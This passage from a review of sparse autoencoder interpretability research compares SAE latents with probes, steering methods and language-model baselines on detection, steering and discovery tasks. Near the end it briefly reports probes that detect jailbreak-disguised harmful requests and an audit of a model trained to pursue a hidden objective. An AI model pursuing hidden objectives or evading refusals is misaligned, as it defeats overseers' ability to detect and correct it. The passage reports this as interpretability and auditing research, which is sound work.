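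Latents that predict mistakes influenced the answer somewhat more than other latents did, at least at some positions, but they did not reliably push it toward the mistake. Their effects also changed direction when the researchers reordered the options or used another template.

An older selection method, adapted for comparison, shows that predicting wrong answers is a weak criterion for choosing latents. Its classifier had an AUROC (the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a right one) of 0.775, only slightly above the 0.761 of a classifier built from random latents. Information about mistakes is apparently spread over so many latents that almost any hundred of them contain some of it.

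Results on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, were more negative. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports ablations of 300 latents chosen for how often they fired and how well they correlated with correctness. Ablating one changed calibration error by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. Steering with the 50 to 300 latents that had looked most beneficial together often made both accuracy and calibration worse. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do SAE research. Several agents found latents that separated texts about a concept from other texts almost perfectly, but very few of these latents steered the model reliably.

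Two other studies found agreement between what activates a latent and what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited camera images in ways that should make a car stop. Latents that responded strongly to the edits also tended to change braking as expected when amplified. *ScopeSAE* (2026) selected latents by whether they were more active on helpful or on harmful responses, and amplifying or suppressing them shifted the model's output in the expected direction. In both studies, the contrast used to find the latents closely matched the behaviour measured afterwards, which could explain the agreement. The driving study also had the advantage of changing the input deliberately instead of relying on correlations between natural images.

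### Effects on other outputs

Most of the negative results concern a single output, such as the log-probability of one answer. A latent that hardly affects that output may still represent something that the network uses elsewhere. In the J-lens experiments, for example, swapping "Spanish" for "French" did not change the language in which the model continued the passage, but it did change other answers. A researcher who had measured only the language of the continuation would have concluded that the model ignored the direction.

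Something similar may explain why the direction that detects a property is often not the one that controls the related behavior. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) cites work by Galeone and colleagues in which the direction that detects invented names differs from the one that makes a model refuse to answer. The detecting direction could still influence what the model writes when it does answer, for example.

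Redundancy between latents can also hide an effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chat models adopt, gives this as a reason to steer in both directions instead of ablating. But steering along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

The reply is reasonable, but it becomes impossible to refute if any failure can be blamed on the choice of output. Several tests would give it content:

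- Researchers can name the other use in advance and choose prompts where the answer depends on it. For a latent that detects Spanish, they could ask which language a passage is in and patch the latent from a French passage.
- They can ablate the latent on ordinary text and measure the KL divergence at the current token and all later ones. The comparison should be with latents that fire about as often and as strongly.
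- They can ablate it together with latents that fire on the same inputs. If only the group has an effect, the information was redundant.

Gradients take little enough compute that researchers can check many outputs, but a slope near zero may only reflect an activation plateau, so they should confirm it with an exact ablation. A latent that passes none of these tests could still matter in some rare context, but its activations, while still evidence about the text, are no longer a reason to think that the network uses it.

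## Tests against simpler methods

A latent that the network uses may still have little practical value if a simpler tool does the same job. Researchers test this by comparing a dictionary with a baseline, a method that needs no dictionary, on a task they can score without referring to features, such as detecting harmful requests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tasks provide evidence unavailable from reconstruction error. The result wouldn't prove whether latents match features, but it helps researchers decide whether to train a dictionary.

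### Detecting a known concept

The usual baseline for detection is a linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues fitted theirs by logistic regression to the activation at the last token of each text. For their SAE probe, they selected the k latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, with k usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those values. If a few latents represent the concept, this probe is less likely to fit accidental patterns, so it should have an advantage when training data are scarce or unreliable.

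They compared the methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly in Gemma 2 9B, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. The baselines also included nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks. They picked the best method on separate validation data and then measured its AUROC on the test data, because picking by test score would favour whichever side had more probes. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without.

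With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but having SAE probes available slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no benefit on average with as few as two training examples or when only 5% of the examples were positive. In the tests with wrong labels, the validation data were unreliable too, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better, even when they flipped up to half of the labels.

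In eight further tasks, the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, and SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would therefore be too broad for this latent.

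Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each latent's highest amount anywhere in the text, which helps when the evidence is spread over many tokens. The baseline received the same treatment, with the highest value of each coordinate of the activation. But individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, so this was a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better one that learns where to look:

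score = Σ_t w_t (v · h_t), where the weights w_t are the softmax of q · h_t over all positions t.

Here h_t is the activation at position t, and q and v are learned vectors. Using the highest amounts raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6% when the baselines used only the last token. Including the new baseline lowered the share to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, describes this as a repeated pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

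Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025 on one task with a clear use in safety, detecting whether a user intends harm. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes for this task on Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They made some harmful-looking requests innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the probes' training data.

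The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the final test. A single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the loss comes from the SAE's reconstruction. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activation, its score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the final test. The reconstruction therefore left out information that mattered mainly for generalisation. In hindsight, they were also less sure that even a perfect SAE should outperform a probe on the original activation. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's features. If it isn't, a probe that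 uses the whole activation has an advantage that improving the SAE would not remove.

### Steering

The largest comparison of steering methods is AxBench. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, they had 144 short training examples, half of which contained the concept. They compared the SAE latents with several other methods:

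- Prompting has another language model write an instruction to include the concept, which goes before the user's request.
- LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small, low-rank change to its weights. LoReFT trains a low-rank change to its activations.
- The difference of means steers along a contrastive direction, here the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones.
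- ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to detect the concept and steer towards it.

The steering score is the one that Wang and colleagues also used, the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, each from 0 to 2. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give zero, so fluent text that ignores the concept earns nothing. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. The table shows averages over the four layers, along with AUROCs for detecting the same concepts:

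| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The two SAE rows use the same dictionary. Choosing the latent that best separates the training examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the shortfall in detection came from misleading descriptions. But 0.917 is only slightly above the 0.914 reached by a classifier that just counts words. Better detection didn't improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than the SAE, which agrees with earlier evidence that detecting a concept and controlling it often require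 different directions.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAE's poor performance to its descriptions, which tend to mention particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation by keeping the Gemma Scope dictionaries and replacing the descriptions. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they computed the share of tokens on which it fired in each post, then looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They discarded tags with few posts and latents with a very low output score, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs per forum.

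On several forums, steering with these latents in Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but stayed below prompting. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so the latents steered well even when Jørgensen and Hansen chose them almost entirely by what activated them. This fits the explanation based on poor descriptions. SAEs with many active latents also steered about as well as very sparse ones.

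The match with LoRA is uncertain because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's 500 concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on their forum tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original descriptions, which suggests that the tags are easier targets. Keeping only 50 pairs per forum also favours concepts that have a good latent. The experiment shows that some latents in a large dictionary steer well, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may not find one that works for it.

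Another way to improve the result is to use many latents at once. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, rank latents by how differently they behave on positive and negative examples. They then add latents whose directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones, in case feature splitting has spread the concept over several latents. The steering vector is a weighted sum of all their decoder directions. The table shows success rates in percent, with one of the four rankings they tested:

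| Model and task | No steering | Difference of means | Linear probe | SAE latents | SAE latents with neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 71.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, detoxification | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 59.8 | 60.1 |
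| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, detoxification | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 71.3 | 75.5 |

The SAE vectors beat the difference of means on all tasks except knowledge conflicts in Gemma 2 2B, where the two were nearly equal. They had most of this advantage even without the neighbours. This may be because the difference of means includes everything that happens to differ between the two sets of examples, and choosing latents filters some of it out. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with prompting or fine-tuning.

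Better selection seems to have closed the gap with the difference of means, at least on some tasks, and perhaps part of the gap with fine-tuning. The gap with prompting remains. Prompting is a demanding baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a form of "controlled damage" to the model, and therefore think it is more useful for research than for products.

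SAEs have had mixed results on the related task of removing a behaviour from a model. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Farrell and colleagues found SAE latents less effective than baselines at making a model forget dangerous biological knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues found that ablating latents worked better than baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when labelled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues consider the regular-expression task rather niche, since "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily.

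### Do better SAEs do better on tasks?

Researchers usually develop SAE designs by improving reconstruction at a given sparsity. *SAEBench* (2025) is a public suite that adds measures closer to actual uses. Besides reconstruction and automated interpretability, it covers probing with a few latents, absorption, unlearning, removing misleading correlations from a classifier, and RAVEL.

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs from this project to compare eight designs, from the original ReLU SAE (October 2023) to the Matryoshka SAE (December 2024). Newer designs were slightly better for probing under standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant. At a fixed dictionary size, SAEs with more active latents made better probes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care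 about. This is consistent with the good benchmark results of Matryoshka SAEs, which have weaker reconstruction.

Smith and colleagues found a related flaw in averaging interpretability scores over latents. For example, a dictionary with 65,536 latents for activations with 2,304 entries could have 2,304 latents that copy the entries, while each of the others fires on one specific pair of words. More than 96% of the latents would then be easy to describe, even though the copying latents do all the reconstruction. Weighting each latent by how often it fires corrects this, because the copying latents fire constantly.

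A suite that compares SAEs only with each other can't show whether any beats a simpler method. A high score doesn't guarantee much either, because partly random dictionaries came close to fully trained ones on some of the same measures.

### Finding what nobody has labelled

Probes, differences of means and fine-tuning all need examples of a concept that somebody has already thought of. A dictionary supplies thousands of candidate concepts without labels, so its advantage over these methods should be greatest when the goal is to discover new concepts.

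Among the latents that best separated their harmful prompts from the harmless ones, Smith and colleagues noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. They corrected this before training the probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, but they did not run a baseline for this step.

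Kantamneni and colleagues compared a dictionary latent with a linear probe on a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. The latent, which fired mostly on punctuation, separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. To see whether a linear probe would reveal this too, they applied one to 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it also responded most to punctuation.

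On a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text had an advantage over logistic regression. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. Both methods revealed suspicious labels, but on the sentences with disputed labels, the latent matched the vote considerably more often than the regression did, probably because a single latent has too little flexibility to learn the labelling errors.

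Describing the differences between two collections of text is a more open-ended task. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses the language model Llama 3.3 70B purely as a reader. The method works as follows:

1. Run every text through the reader and record the highest amount each latent reaches.
2. Find the latents whose activity differs most between the two collections.
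3. Have a language model check and rewrite the latents' descriptions and turn the largest differences into a few hypotheses.
4. Have a language model judge each text to see whether the hypothesised difference is real.

The SAE method found, for instance, that Grok 4 was more likely than nine other models to point out ambiguities in a question. As a baseline, a language model compared pairs of answers directly and summarised the differences. The baseline's confirmed hypotheses described smaller differences, on average, than the SAE method's. The baseline also used more tokens: 3.3 million against 700,000 to compare two models, and 25.3 million against 3.5 million in a larger comparison. The SAE method saves more with each further question because the latent activations can be reused, although training an SAE for a model of this size takes a lot of compute.

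The same project searched for latents that often occur together. The researchers planted unusual combinations, such as Croatian text with many emojis, in a collection of 10,000 texts. The SAE method found them even when they were rare, while a language model that read the whole collection found them unreliably. In real internet comments, the SAE linked offensive language to religion, race and gender, while the baseline mentioned only religion. However, neither SAE latents nor ordinary text embeddings could group real tweets by their known sentiment. The positive results are some of the best evidence for dictionaries, but they concern the contents of texts, so they don't show that the latents match features the reader model uses.

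In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke the behaviour and analysis of the training data. But semantic search, which retrieves passages by their meaning, was also a good baseline, so the result is weaker evidence for SAEs in particular.

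In an earlier success, Marks and colleagues used sparse feature circuits to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well.

### The dispute over practical value

Defenders of SAEs can reply that most of the negative results come from tasks that don't need SAEs, because a concept with good labels can be detected without a dictionary. Wu and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that the supervised methods in AxBench require the concepts in advance and could complement SAEs. The comparisons of text collections and the question-mark latent also support the argument.

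Smith and colleagues think it doesn't go far enough. They don't consider any single failure decisive, but they think that if SAEs were a major advance, compelling cases where SAEs beat baselines should be easier to find. There are also baselines for discovery, and language models that can read large amounts of text are strong ones. The remaining argument for SAEs is then partly about cost, which depends on how many people share a dictionary and how many questions they use it to answer.

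Detection and discovery also both face the objection that dictionaries are not unique. Training with another random seed or dictionary size yields different latents, so the absence of a latent doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. For discovery, the harm depends on the purpose. When a researcher can check each suggestion independently, as when comparing text collections, a misleading latent wastes only some time. The harm can be greater in an audit for dangerous objectives, because a particular training run may miss the one latent that matters. Training several dictionaries would reduce this risk but require more compute.

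The laboratories have changed their priorities but still use dictionaries. In 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team was deprioritising basic research on SAEs and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They planned to compare models before and after training and to interpret models that reason step by step, while keeping SAEs as one tool among several. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, a public suite of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. Anthropic shifted its emphasis to transcoders and attribution graphs in 2025, but its 2026 work on the Jacobian lens still used SAE latents for comparison.

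Much of the 2026 research done outside the laboratories, including the steering experiments by Jørgensen and Hansen, uses dictionaries that others trained. The survey by Barez and colleagues discusses SAEs alongside older methods such as principal component analysis, supervised alternatives, and networks trained to be sparse from the start. It also distinguishes "pragmatic" interpretability, which judges methods by results on practical tasks, from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims for a complete account of a model's mechanisms.
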